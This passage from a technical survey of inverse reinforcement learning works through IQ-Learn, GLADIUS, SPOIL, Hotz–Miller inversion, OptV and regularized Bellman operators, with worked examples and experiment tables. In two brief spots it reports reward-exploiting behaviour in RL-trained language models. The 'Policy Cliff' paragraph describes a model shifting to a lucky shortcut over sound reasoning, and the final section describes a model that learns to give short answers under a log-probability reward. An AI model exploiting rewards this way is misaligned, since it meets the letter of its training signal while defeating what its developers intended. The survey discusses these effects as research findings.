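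The continuous-action version of IQ-Learn has a second source of variance because it estimates V(s') from a sampled action, as Q(s',a') − log π(a'|s'). If the actor matches the softmax policy, this expression has the same value for every action and adds no variance. If the actor has not yet matched that policy, squaring the expression adds another bias, even when the dynamics are deterministic.

### Estimating the average next value

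Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove the bias with an auxiliary function ζ(s,a), which estimates E[V(s')]. The variance of V(s') is the smallest average squared error that any such estimate can achieve. Subtracting that error therefore leaves the squared reward:

r(s,a)² = max over ζ of E[(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))² − γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a))²].

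This works with one next state because the V(s')² terms cancel when the two squares are expanded. What remains is linear in V(s'), so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. In the example where V(s') is 0 or 2, the best ζ is 1, and the correction, once multiplied by c, subtracts exactly the excess of 0.2025.

Their method, called GLADIUS, is the estimator described earlier that adds a Bellman penalty at an anchor action to the likelihood. It applies the correction to that penalty, and training alternates between two steps:

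1. Keep Q fixed and fit ζ(s,a) to the observed values V(s') by least squares.
2. Keep ζ fixed and change Q to reduce the likelihood loss plus the corrected Bellman error.

The final reward is Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). Computing it requires no model of the transition probabilities, and unlike the single-transition estimate Q(s,a) − γV(s'), it doesn't depend on which next state occurred.

The correction brings back a second optimization, so the problem again maximizes over one function and minimizes over another. The new inner problem is much easier than the old one because fitting ζ is ordinary regression and involves no planning. But ζ must be refit as Q changes. If ζ is wrong by e, the corrected square is too small by γ²e². In the example, leaving ζ at 0 when it should be 1 makes the penalty 0.2025 too small, which is as large as the original bias and in the opposite direction.

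Kang and colleagues prove that the statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N with N samples, and the optimization error in proportion to T^(−1/4) after T gradient steps. Halving the optimization error could therefore take 16 times as many steps. The convergence result depends on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz conditions described earlier.

They also warn that the Q-function from IQ-Learn may not satisfy the Bellman equation, so computing a reward from it isn't valid. Q may indeed fail to satisfy the equation for the expert's true reward, but it satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward T*Q by construction.

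Kang and colleagues recommend behavioural cloning for anyone who only needs to imitate the expert in the same environment. Every solution to their inverse reinforcement learning problem also minimizes the cloning loss, but most minimizers of the cloning loss have the wrong levels of Q. Cloning is therefore the easier problem, and it has no double-sampling bias because its loss contains no next states.

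The same idea can correct any of the earlier regularizers. In the conjugate formula φ(r) = min over t of f(t) + t·r, the expression being minimized is linear in r for a fixed t, so a single next state is again enough for an unbiased estimate. The auxiliary function is t(s,a), and its best value is φ'(r), which equals the occupancy ratio ρ/ρ_E at the solution. The program would then have to maximize over Q while minimizing over t, so removing the bias for a general φ again requires learning a second function.

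### A saddle-point method without a reward penalty

Another solution is to drop the penalty. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, use the objective

ℒ(π,Q) = E_ρE[Q(s,a) − Q(s,π)],

where Q(s,π) is the average of Q(s,·) over the actions of π. This is IQ-Learn's J(π,Q) without the entropy or the regularizer. It contains no next states, so the data only need to include states and actions.

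The objective ℒ(π,Q^π) equals the expert's average reward minus that of π, where Q^π is the ordinary Q-function of π for the true reward, without entropy. The true reward and Q^π are unknown, but the learner can consider every Q in a class that contains Q^π. If ℒ(π,Q) is at most ε for all of them, the average reward of π is at most ε below the expert's.

IQ-Learn minimizes over policies first and then searches over Q. Without entropy, the first step gives E_ρE[Q(s,a) − max Q(s,·)]. This is never positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero whenever Q is the same for all actions, but such a Q provides no information about the policy. Moulin and colleagues add that this function can be far from smooth, which they say forces IQ-Learn to rely heavily on regularization. They reverse the order and search for the policy whose worst case over Q is best.

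Their algorithm, SPOIL, repeats two steps. The critic chooses the Q that maximizes ℒ for the current policy, and the actor multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ(s,a)), where η is a step size, and normalizes. It finally returns one of the policies it produced, chosen at random. For Q-functions that are linear in d features, the critic's step has a simple formula, which points the weights in the direction of the expert's average features minus the policy's, with both averages taken over the expert's states.

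The guarantee requires the chosen class to contain the Q-function of every policy. This is a strong condition on the environment, but the method needs no assumption about the expert, who may choose actions based on the whole history. In the linear case, SPOIL needs about d/((1 − γ)²ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within about ε of the expert's average reward. For general classes, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁴. The general result also relies on the critic finding the best Q exactly, which may be computationally intractable for a neural network.

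These guarantees cover the policy's performance but not recovering a reward. The critic's Q-functions are worst cases for particular policies, and none has to be the expert's soft Q-function.

Moulin and colleagues tested the linear version of SPOIL in a simulated environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and 7 features. It performed well whether the expert's policy was a simple softmax or a three-layer neural network. Behavioural cloning did much worse with the neural-network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert. The environment in this test was much simpler than the policy class, and they acknowledge that cloning should do better when the policy class is the simpler of the two. On three standard control tasks, a neural-network version of SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn. The theoretical guarantees don't apply to that version, because it replaced the critic's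 exact maximization with a single gradient step and the actor's update with soft Q-learning.

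## Which other Bellman equations can be inverted, and who did it first?

Researchers worked backwards from values to rewards before IQ-Learn. By 1993 economists could recover differences in value from observed choices, and by the late 1990s control engineers were computing the costs for which a given value function is optimal. In the 2010s machine-learning researchers inverted the ordinary Bellman equation, which has a maximum and no entropy term. These groups used different Bellman equations, but much the same proof works for all of them.

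### Random shocks in place of an entropy bonus

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) modelled how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at a bus company, decided when to replace an engine. At each step, the model adds a random shock ε(a) to each action's payoff, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where Q is the soft Q-function.

Suppose the shocks are independent and have a Gumbel distribution:

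Pr(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−(x − δ))).

Setting δ to −0.577 makes the average shock zero. The probability that every Q(s,a) + ε(a) is at most x is the product of the separate probabilities, which is

exp(−e^(−(x − δ)) · Σ exp Q(s,·)).

This is the same Gumbel distribution shifted up by log Σ exp Q(s,·), so the best action has an average value of log Σ exp Q(s,·). A similar calculation shows that action a is best with probability exp Q(s,a)/Σ exp Q(s,·). The value, the policy and the Bellman equation are therefore the same as with an entropy bonus.

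The entropy bonus also has a counterpart in the shock model. Kang shows that the average shock to an action when the agent chooses it is −log π(a|s). In the two-state example, the agent stays at A with probability 3/4. The average shock is 0.288 when it stays and 1.386 when it moves. The second is larger because the agent moves only if the shocks favour moving. Weighting these averages by 3/4 and 1/4 gives 0.562, which is the entropy of the choice at A.

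### Hotz–Miller inversion

Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm solves the Bellman equation again for every candidate set of payoffs. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, observed that such costs had deterred researchers from estimating any but the simplest models. Their alternative starts from how often people choose each action. With Gumbel shocks, the softmax formula gives

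Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log [π(a|s)/π(b|s)].

Hotz and Miller prove that choice probabilities determine these differences for a general class of shock distributions, but their sizes depend on which distribution the observer assumes. If an agent stays at A 75% of the time, the difference is 1.099 with Gumbel shocks and 1.22 with normal shocks of the same variance.

A follow-up paper, *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994), describes the result as a one-to-one mapping between valuation functions and choice probabilities. More exactly, the probabilities correspond to differences in value. Recovering payoffs from behaviour also requires the inverse Bellman operator and an assumption that fixes the level of Q in each state.

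An irreversible action makes the second step especially simple. In Hotz and Miller's illustration, a couple decides in each period whether to be sterilized, after which there are no more decisions about having children. The value of stopping is then easy to compute from the payoffs, and one choice probability gives the value of any later state:

V(s') = Q(s',stop) − log π(stop|s').

For example, suppose stopping is worth zero in every state and γ = 0.9. If 25% of couples stop now, continuing has a Q-value of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.099. If 20% stop in every possible next state, V(s') is −log 0.2 = 1.609. The payoff from continuing for one period is therefore 1.099 − 0.9 · 1.609 = −0.350. Most couples still continue because they can then choose again later. This calculation applies T* to Q-values computed from choice frequencies, with stopping as the anchor action.

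When no action ends the problem, Hotz and Miller add up payoffs and average shocks over all possible futures, weighted by estimated choice and transition probabilities. This amounts to computing the soft Q-function of the estimated policy for each candidate reward, so it uses the fixed-policy operator T^π to go from r to Q. The matrix (I − γP^π)⁻¹ doesn't depend on the reward, so a program can compute it once and reuse it.

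The method tolerates errors in the estimated policy well. Suppose an observer of the two-state agent uses the correct rewards but estimates the chance of staying at A as 70% instead of the true 75%. The softmax of the resulting Q-function gives a 74.9% chance of staying. The error shrinks because the true policy maximizes the soft value, so a small mistake in the policy barely changes that value.

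Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, place these economic methods in a common framework with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They prove that the maximum causal entropy method is equivalent to Rust's algorithm when the reward is a weighted sum of features. They also describe a 2002 refinement by Aguirregabiria and Mira, which replaces the first policy estimate with the fitted softmax policy and repeats the procedure. This usually takes fewer than ten rounds and converges to Rust's solution if the first estimate is close enough.

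These methods avoid planning inside each reward update, but they need the transition probabilities. Kang points out that these probabilities become very hard to estimate when the state has many dimensions, which is also when Rust's algorithm becomes too slow.

### Reading a cost from a value function

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, trace inverse optimal control to Kálmán's work on stability. Later control engineers designed a value function that guaranteed a stable system, then found the cost for which it was optimal. This required some guesswork but no demonstrations. Dvijotham and Todorov instead estimate the value function from an expert's behaviour and compute the cost from it with an explicit formula.

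Their method applies to linearly solvable Markov decision processes, in which the controller chooses the probabilities π(x'|x) of the next state directly. Left alone, the system follows passive dynamics p(x'|x). The controller pays a cost q(x) for being in state x, plus KL(π ‖ p) for changing the dynamics. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x until the process ends. The best policy is proportional to p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')), and the Bellman equation can be rearranged to give

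q(x) = v(x) + log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')), with the sum over x'.

This equation has the same structure as T*, with costs in place of rewards and next states in place of actions. It is called "linearly solvable" because it becomes linear when written in terms of exp(−v).

The algorithm, OptV, chooses v to maximize the likelihood of the observed transitions. Its loss for a transition from x to x' is

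v(x') + log Σ p(y|x) exp(−v(y)), with the sum over y.

The loss is convex in v but not in exp(−v). Suppose that at a junction the passive dynamics go left or right with equal probability, but the expert goes left 80% of the time. Then v must be log 4 = 1.386 higher on the right than on the left. If v is 1 on the left and 2 at the junction, the cost of the junction is 2 − 1.470 = 0.530, where 1.470 is −log of the average of exp(−v) over the two next states under the passive dynamics.

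Dvijotham and Todorov emphasize that the policy determines the cost uniquely in this setting, unlike in ordinary Markov decision processes. This uniqueness comes from assuming that q depends only on the state and that KL divergence measures the cost of control. The policy at each state then determines the differences in v between possible next states. If these differences connect all the states, v is known up to a constant, which cancels in q wherever the process continues.

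They also fit q directly in a version called OptQ. The loss is also convex in q, but evaluating it requires solving the planning problem at every step. They show that Ziebart and colleagues' original 2008 maximum-entropy method is the special case of OptQ with uniform passive dynamics. On grid worlds, OptQ gave the same answer as OptV but took about 20 times as long.

Those grid worlds were ordinary Markov decision processes, so Dvijotham and Todorov first had to approximate them with linearly solvable ones. They give no guarantee for this approximation. Given exact visit frequencies, the recovered policy cost 6% more than the optimal one on a small grid and 0.3% more on a larger one. Sanghvi and colleagues object that parameters fitted to a value function may not transfer to a new environment. The objection applies to v, but OptV also produces q, which can transfer if the model of control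 costs is correct.

### The hard-max operator and imitation

In machine learning, Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked whether estimating a reward is worthwhile when the goal is to learn from an expert. Their later work connects the two approaches through an operator that uses an ordinary maximum:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s',·)].

Imitation learning can be treated as classification, where a classifier scores each action in each state and the expert's action is the correct label. In *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Piot, Geist and Pietquin show that the inverse optimal Bellman operator maps the solutions of this problem one-to-one onto those of inverse reinforcement learning. Applying the operator to the classifier's scores, treated as Q-values, therefore gives a reward that makes the classifier's chosen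 actions optimal.

The correspondence uses set-policies, which assign each state a set of acceptable actions instead of a single action, so they can represent ties. With the Q-values of the two-state example, staying is the best action at A, but both actions are equally good at B. The corresponding rewards are 0.549 for staying at A, −0.549 for moving from B, and zero for the other two actions. Requiring the optimal actions to be exactly the expert's set rules out a reward of zero everywhere, unless the expert accepts every action in every state.

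Without entropy, the expert's policy is deterministic and shows only which of two Q-values is larger, whereas a softmax policy also determines the size of the difference. For example, raising Q(A,stay) from 1.099 to 100 would not change the best action at A. The hard-max map is still one-to-one, but a larger set of Q-functions is consistent with the expert's behaviour.

### What IQ-Learn added

IQ-Learn's main contribution was to substitute the inverse operator into the regularized max-min objective, which left an objective over Q alone. The method needs no model of the transition probabilities and works with neural networks, although random transitions bias the sampled regularizer. Hotz and Miller's method needed transition probabilities to compute values, and Dvijotham and Todorov's needed the passive dynamics and applied only to a special kind of control problem.

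ValueDICE had already used a similar change of variables, but it had no entropy bonus and so still needed a separate minimization over policies. Without a reward penalty, IQ-Learn's objective reduces to the likelihood of the expert's actions, which the economists and OptV had already used as their starting point.

### Other regularizers

Shannon entropy is only one way to make a policy random. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, allow any strongly convex penalty Ω on the action probabilities. The value of a state becomes

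V(s) = max over π of E_π[Q(s,a)] − Ω(π(·|s)) = Ω*(Q(s,·)),

where Ω* is the convex conjugate of Ω. Strong convexity ensures that only one policy attains the maximum, and this policy is the gradient of Ω*. For Ω(π) = Σ π log π, Ω* is log-sum-exp and its gradient is the softmax.

The inverse operator is now Q − γE[Ω*(Q(s',·))]. It is one-to-one because Ω* has the only two properties of log-sum-exp that the contraction proof uses: raising Q-values never lowers V, and adding a constant to every Q-value in a state adds the same constant to V. The ordinary maximum also has these properties, as does the expected maximum of Q(s,a) + ε(a) for shocks of any distribution with a finite mean. The Bellman equations in Hotz and Miller's more general models can therefore be inverted in the same way.

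Jeon and colleagues (2021) extended the inverse problem to this class in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the expert gives every action a positive probability and Ω is differentiable, Q(s,a) equals the derivative of Ω with respect to π(a|s), plus an arbitrary constant for each state. With Shannon entropy, this derivative is log π(a|s) + 1, which gives the Hotz–Miller formula for differences in value between actions.

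Tsallis entropy gives a different formula. One version has the penalty Ω(π) = ½(Σ π² − 1). With two actions, let p be the probability of the first and let d = Q₁ − Q₂. The agent then maximizes

Q₂ + pd + p(1 − p).

The derivative with respect to p is d + 1 − 2p, so when d is between −1 and 1, the best choice is p = (1 + d)/2, which gives V = Q₂ + (1 + d)²/4. If one Q-value exceeds the other by 1 or more, the agent always takes the better action and V is the larger Q-value. The table shows the results of applying three inverse operators to the Q-function from the two-state example.

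| | Shannon entropy | Tsallis entropy | Hard max |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(A) | 1.386 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| V(B) | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 |
| r(A,stay) | 0.405 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| r(A,move) | −0.347 | −0.125 | 0 |
| r(B,stay) | −0.347 | −0.125 | 0 |
| r(B,move) | −0.693 | −0.549 | −0.549 |
| Chance of "stay" at A | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of "stay" at B | 50% | 50% | Any |

The choice of regularizer also changes what an observer infers from behaviour. If an agent stays 75% of the time, its Q-values differ by 1.099 under Shannon entropy but by 2 · 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 under Tsallis entropy. If it always stays, an observer assuming Tsallis entropy can infer only that the difference is at least 1. Lowering Q(A,move) from 0 to −5 would then lower the reward for moving by 5 without changing the policy or any other reward. This ambiguity is in addition to the one from potential shaping.

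But the same property helps with the motorway exit that no recorded trip takes. Under Shannon entropy, the exit's fitted reward falls without limit. A Tsallis policy gives the exit zero probability once its Q-value is low enough, and the slope of the objective with respect to the exit's reward is then zero, so the reward can stay finite even without a penalty.

The derivation of J* also works for these regularizers, with Ω* in place of log-sum-exp, and so does the proof that J* is concave when φ is non-decreasing. With φ(x) = x, the objective is still the expert's average of Q(s,a) − V(s), but this is generally no longer the log-likelihood of the expert's actions.

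### When the policy can jump

With a hard maximum, a tiny change in Q can completely change the policy. In the last column of the table, the two actions at B are tied. Adding 0.001 to Q(B,move) makes moving the only optimal action, and subtracting 0.001 makes staying the only one. The rewards change by at most 0.001 in either case. With the softmax, the same addition raises the chance of moving only from 50% to 50.025%.

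*The Policy Cliff* uses this contrast to explain sudden changes in the behaviour of language models trained by reinforcement learning. It proves that the optimal Q-function changes continuously with the reward, with the same bound as in the soft case, but the set of best actions may not. For example, if a model is rewarded only for the correct final answer, sound reasoning and a lucky shortcut can have the same value. A small penalty for length could then move all the probability to the shortcut.

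The paper also proves that entropy regularization makes the policy continuous, but sometimes leads the agent to choose worse actions. At a temperature of 0.01, the chance of moving rises to 52.5% after the same change of 0.001, but the jump returns as the temperature approaches zero.

### Text of any length

The contraction argument needs more care when there are infinitely many states. This is the case in *SequenceMatch*, where Cundy and Ermon rely on discounting to keep the map one-to-one among bounded Q-functions. The backspace action is one reason to keep γ below 1, because a model that can delete a token and write it again returns to an earlier state, and the undiscounted proof by Rafailov and colleagues then does not apply.

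Cundy and Ermon also have to show that the maximum over rewards and the minimum over policies can be swapped. This requires the set of occupancy measures to be compact, which is not guaranteed with infinitely many states. Discounting helps here too, because it limits the weight of long texts. If the model starts from an empty text, it needs at least n steps to reach n tokens, so texts with n or more tokens have a total weight of at most γⁿ. With γ = 0.9 and n = 100, this is less than 0.00003.

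In practice, they suggest keeping the logits within some large range so that the expected chi-squared loss is finite. This also keeps Q bounded, which the uniqueness proof requires.

### Average reward

For average-reward problems, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* restores the contraction through the condition described earlier, known as minorization. If ξ(s') is the minimum probability of reaching s' that all states and actions share, the inverse operator becomes

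r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ [P(s'|s,a) − ξ(s')] V(s'), with the sum over s'.

A noisy version of the two-state example satisfies the condition. In this version, each action leads to the intended state with probability 0.8 and to the other state with probability 0.2. Every action therefore reaches each state with probability at least 0.2, so ξ is 0.2 for both states. Subtracting ξ leaves only a weight of 0.6 on the intended state, so the operator is the same as in the original deterministic problem with γ = 0.6.

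With the usual Q-values, the rewards are 0.267 and −0.416 at A, and −0.416 and −0.832 at B, with "stay" listed first. The subtracted part, 0.2 · (1.386 + 0.693) = 0.416, is the average reward plus entropy per step under the softmax policy.

This approach fixes the free constant in Q by convention. Adding 1 to every Q-value now adds 0.4 to every reward, so the map is one-to-one. But adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change behaviour, so demonstrations still can't determine the constant. The paper also mentions the alternative of measuring functions by the gap between their largest and smallest values, which ignores constants.

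Many simple models fail the minorization condition, including the paper's example of malware spreading through a network. A device at the highest level of infection stays there if its owner does nothing and returns to the lowest level if it is repaired, so the two actions have no next state in common. The example doesn't need the contraction because its rewards are weighted sums of features, and for such rewards the paper solves a convex problem over occupancy measures instead.

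Inversion has another limitation in mean-field games, where each agent's reward can depend on how the whole population is distributed across states. The paper assumes this distribution is known and fixes it at the one in the demonstrations, so the soft Q-function determines the rewards only for that distribution. If many drivers changed their routes at once, the rewards for each road could change, and the new rewards could not be recovered from the old Q-function.

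## What have experiments shown?

If the change of variables is sound, searching over Q-functions should find the same rewards as searching over rewards, but faster. Garg and colleagues tested this on a grid world, where an agent moves between squares. They compared IQ-Learn with an open-source version of Ziebart's 2008 maximum-entropy method, which makes a backward pass to compute soft values for each new reward. IQ-Learn, which skips that pass, recovered very similar rewards and ran more than three times as fast.

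The agreement is a good check on the algebra, but it doesn't show that either method found the agent's true reward, because behaviour in one environment can't determine it. The speed-up is far below the factor of 1,375 in the earlier illustration, probably because planning on a small grid takes little work. One grid can't show how the saving grows with problem size.

A second small test, a version of the three-state "loop" problem, examines recovery from a bad state over 100 steps. From the starting state, the right action leads to a good state or a bad one with equal probability, and from the bad state one action leads back to the good one. The single demonstration happens to go straight to the good state, so it contains no data on how to recover. Over five runs, behavioural cloning earned an average reward of 54, and IQ-Learn earned 100 every time.

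IQ-Learn succeeded because it could interact with the environment, so its objective included its own visits to the bad state. The offline loss would never update a table of Q-values at that state. SQIL, which uses fixed rewards, also scored 100 in every run. The test therefore shows the value of interacting with the environment, but not any particular advantage of the inverse operator.

### Imitation with practice

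The best-known results for IQ-Learn come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots learn to hop, run or walk. Garg and colleagues trained each method on one demonstration and on interaction with the simulator. The table shows the average reward per episode. DAC is a method related to GAIL that reuses past experience.

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
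| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn reached at least 93% of the expert's score on every task. Its lead was largest on Humanoid, the hardest of the five, where the next-best method, ValueDICE, reached 12%. IQ-Learn stayed ahead with more data, scoring 5,288 on Humanoid with ten demonstrations, while ValueDICE and behavioural cloning each scored about 2,000.

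The experts in these tests were soft actor-critic agents, which maximize reward plus entropy, as IQ-Learn assumes experts do. Human demonstrators may fit that assumption less well. The Atari experiments partly test how IQ-Learn performs when the assumption doesn't hold, because their experts were trained with deep Q-learning, which has no entropy bonus. With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 807 on Space Invaders against the expert's 823, and 320 on Breakout against 376. It beat the expert on Q*bert but scored only 3,025 on BeamRider against the expert's 4,295. GAIL and ValueDICE were still close to random play after a million steps.

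Al-Hafez and colleagues retested IQ-Learn in 2023, running all the methods in one software framework. The original code estimates the learner's average reward with the telescoping identity on some tasks and by averaging the learner's rewards directly on others. When Al-Hafez and colleagues ran both variants on every task, direct averaging did badly on Hopper, Walker and a new task with an Atlas robot, three tasks where episodes often end early.

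The LS-IQ paper suggests that IQ-Learn has a termination bias because it gives the end of an episode a value of zero. LS-IQ instead treats the final state as one that gives the same reward forever. With reward labels of 2 for the expert and −2 for the learner, and γ = 0.99, that state is worth 200 for the expert and −200 for the learner. In a toy task where a point has to reach a goal without entering a zone that ends the episode, IQ-Learn often failed. Changing only the value of the final state was enough to solve the task.

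LS-IQ matched or outperformed the other methods in tests with 1 to 25 demonstrations. The extra critic that corrects the policy update for a learner-dependent penalty made little difference, so the flaw it addresses in IQ-Learn's theory may matter little in practice. Using a fixed target for Q on expert data helped significantly, although Al-Hafez and colleagues justify that step only by intuition.

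### Imitation from recordings alone

When IQ-Learn trains offline, without interacting with the environment, it is behavioural cloning plus a penalty on rewards, so only the penalty can give it an advantage over cloning. The advantage was large on small problems. Garg and colleagues used three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They kept only every 5th or 20th step of each demonstration. With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole, ahead of cloning, ValueDICE and two other offline methods.

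They also tried to show that the gain comes from using the dynamics. On CartPole, again with one trajectory, they compared γ = 0.99 with γ = 0, which removes the next state from the loss. Training was stable with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0 it was unstable and the agent's performance decayed.

This fits their explanation, but besides removing the next state, setting γ to zero turns the penalty on rewards into a penalty on Q-values. That pulls all Q-values towards zero and makes the policy more random. Shuffling the next states among the recorded transitions while keeping γ = 0.99 would help to separate the two effects.

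On harder tasks, offline IQ-Learn has done much worse. Hoang and colleagues gave it 1,000 expert transitions on each of five MuJoCo tasks and 100 on each of four tasks with a simulated robot arm. In the next table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert about 100.

| Method | Data | MuJoCo average | Robot-arm average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Expert only | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| IQ-Learn | Expert only | −0.8 | 35.6 |
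| IQ-Learn | Expert and weaker demonstrators | −12.7 | 4.5 |
| SPRINQL | Expert and weaker demonstrators, ranked | 78.3 | 68.2 |

SPRINQL outperformed the expert-only methods, but the comparison is uneven because SPRINQL also received 35,000 extra transitions per MuJoCo task, 15,000 per robot-arm task, and a ranking of the demonstrators by quality. IQ-Learn performed worse when it was given the same extra data without the ranking, since it then imitated the weak demonstrators too.

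Comparing IQ-Learn's own scores across the two studies is more informative. A full MuJoCo trajectory has at most 1,000 steps, so Hoang and colleagues supplied about as much expert data as the one-demonstration test above. On Humanoid, IQ-Learn reached 98% of the expert's score with practice and 2.4 on this scale without it. The two studies used different experts and settings, but such a large gap suggests that most of the success came from practice.

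The penalty can still help a lot offline. On the simplest robot-arm task, moving the gripper to a target, IQ-Learn scored 97.7 and cloning scored 13.9. It is unclear why the penalty helped so much there and not on MuJoCo.

Online practice also helped when conditions changed. Garg and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach a target that moves between episodes. With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 325 offline and 735 online, compared with about 990 for an expert. Cloning scored 325 even with 50 demonstrations. In a LunarLander test, the lander started in the corner of the screen instead of the middle. The offline agent tended to fly off the screen, while the online agent learned to move back to the middle and then land as the expert did.

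### The choice of divergence

The theory allows many divergences, but there is little evidence on which works best. Garg and colleagues compared four of them offline on LunarLander, with one expert trajectory and ten random seeds. Jensen–Shannon, squared Hellinger and chi-squared performed about equally well, and KL did worse.

Garg and colleagues compared three formulas for reverse KL. The repaired version, with f(t) = t log t − t + 1, did about as well as the Donsker–Varadhan formula that ValueDICE uses. The plain version, with f(t) = t log t, did noticeably worse, although all three represent the same divergence. They suggest that the cause is a problem with the set of Q-functions that the plain version favours, but don't say exactly what the problem is.

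A possible explanation is that the plain version lowers every reward by 1. In a process that never ends, with γ = 0.99, this lowers every Q-value by 100, and a neural network whose outputs start near zero has to shift them that far during training. LunarLander episodes do end, so the lower rewards can also cause a termination bias. Either effect would worsen KL's results for reasons unrelated to KL as a measure of distance.

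On LunarLander, chi-squared performed like the two divergences that stay finite where the expert has no data. The theory might suggest otherwise, because chi-squared can become infinite there, as reverse KL can. Perhaps the distinction matters little for a neural network that trains for a limited time, or perhaps LunarLander is too easy to reveal it. One task with four actions isn't enough to tell, and the experiment didn't test continuous actions or online training, where the learner's own data enter the objective. Garg and colleagues used chi-squared for all the harder tasks, after finding Wasserstein-1 more difficult to stabilize.

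### Recovered rewards

Garg and colleagues measured the correlation between the recovered rewards and the true ones. It was 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong. Hopper is the only environment for which they specify that they compared episode totals. The CartPole figure must also refer to totals, because the true reward in CartPole is 1 at every step and correlation with a constant is undefined.

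A high correlation between recovered and true total rewards is easy to achieve. In CartPole, the true total is the length of the episode, so any recovered reward that stays near some positive constant would give a correlation close to 1. On Hopper, GAIL's rewards reached a correlation of 0.90, and even SQIL, which does not infer the expert's reward, reached 0.72.

Potential shaping makes the problem worse. Take the two-state example and shape its reward with c(A) = −2 and c(B) = 0:

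| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.405 | −0.595 |
| A, move | −0.347 | −2.347 |
| B, stay | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| B, move | −0.693 | 0.307 |

Shaping lowers the discounted total of every infinite trajectory from A by 2, so the true and shaped totals have a correlation of 1. Across the four actions, however, the true and shaped rewards have a correlation of −0.16, and the action with the lowest true reward has the highest shaped reward. Undiscounted totals are a slightly stricter test because the shaping terms don't fully cancel, but with γ = 0.99 only 1% of c(s) remains at each intermediate step.

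Hoang and colleagues ran a similar test on five MuJoCo tasks. They added increasing noise to a trained agent's actions and compared its return under the recovered reward with its true return. SPRINQL's returns rose in line with the true returns on every task. A version without the reward penalty, which they describe as an adaptation of IQ-Learn, failed on some of them. Noise makes the agent worse at everything, so a reward can pass just by scoring skilled behaviour above clumsy behaviour. Failing is therefore more informative than passing, and here the failure suggests that the penalty is essential to the method.

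The experiments above change the starting position or the target, but not how actions lead to next states. A harder test would be to change these transition probabilities, train a new agent on the recovered reward and check whether it does what the expert would do.

### Token rewards from fine-tuned language models

Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model on expert text is a special case of IQ-Learn, so the fine-tuned model should contain a reward for every token. Li and colleagues tried to use that reward to improve the model further. In theory, this should not help, because the model is already soft-optimal for the reward that the inverse operator returns. Training on that reward with the same entropy bonus would produce the same model.

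Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, instead rewards each token with its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. The reward is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half, so it pushes the model further in the direction it was already moving.

They fine-tuned four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 examples from the Open-Orca dataset, then applied reinforcement learning with the same prompts. GPT-4o compared answers from after reinforcement learning with those of the fine-tuned model on three sets of instructions. Ties counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10.

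| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74, 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83, 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23, 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32, 5.54 |

All 12 win rates are above 50%. They are higher than those of SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that learn only from demonstrations, though often by just a few points. To test whether per-token rewards matter, Li and colleagues also gave the same total reward all at once at the end of each answer. This lowered the win rates by 11 to 14 points for Mistral, but by less than 6 for the other models.

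The checkpoint was crucial. When the reward was the log-probability alone, the model did worse than its fine-tuned starting point in 11 of 12 comparisons. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total and the model learns to give short answers.

Another variant added back the soft values, using log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s'), the reward that the inverse operator gives when γ = 1. It beat the fine-tuned model in all 12 comparisons but trailed the full method by 2 to 9 points. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to noise in V. A more basic difficulty is that fine-tuning does not determine the level of V.

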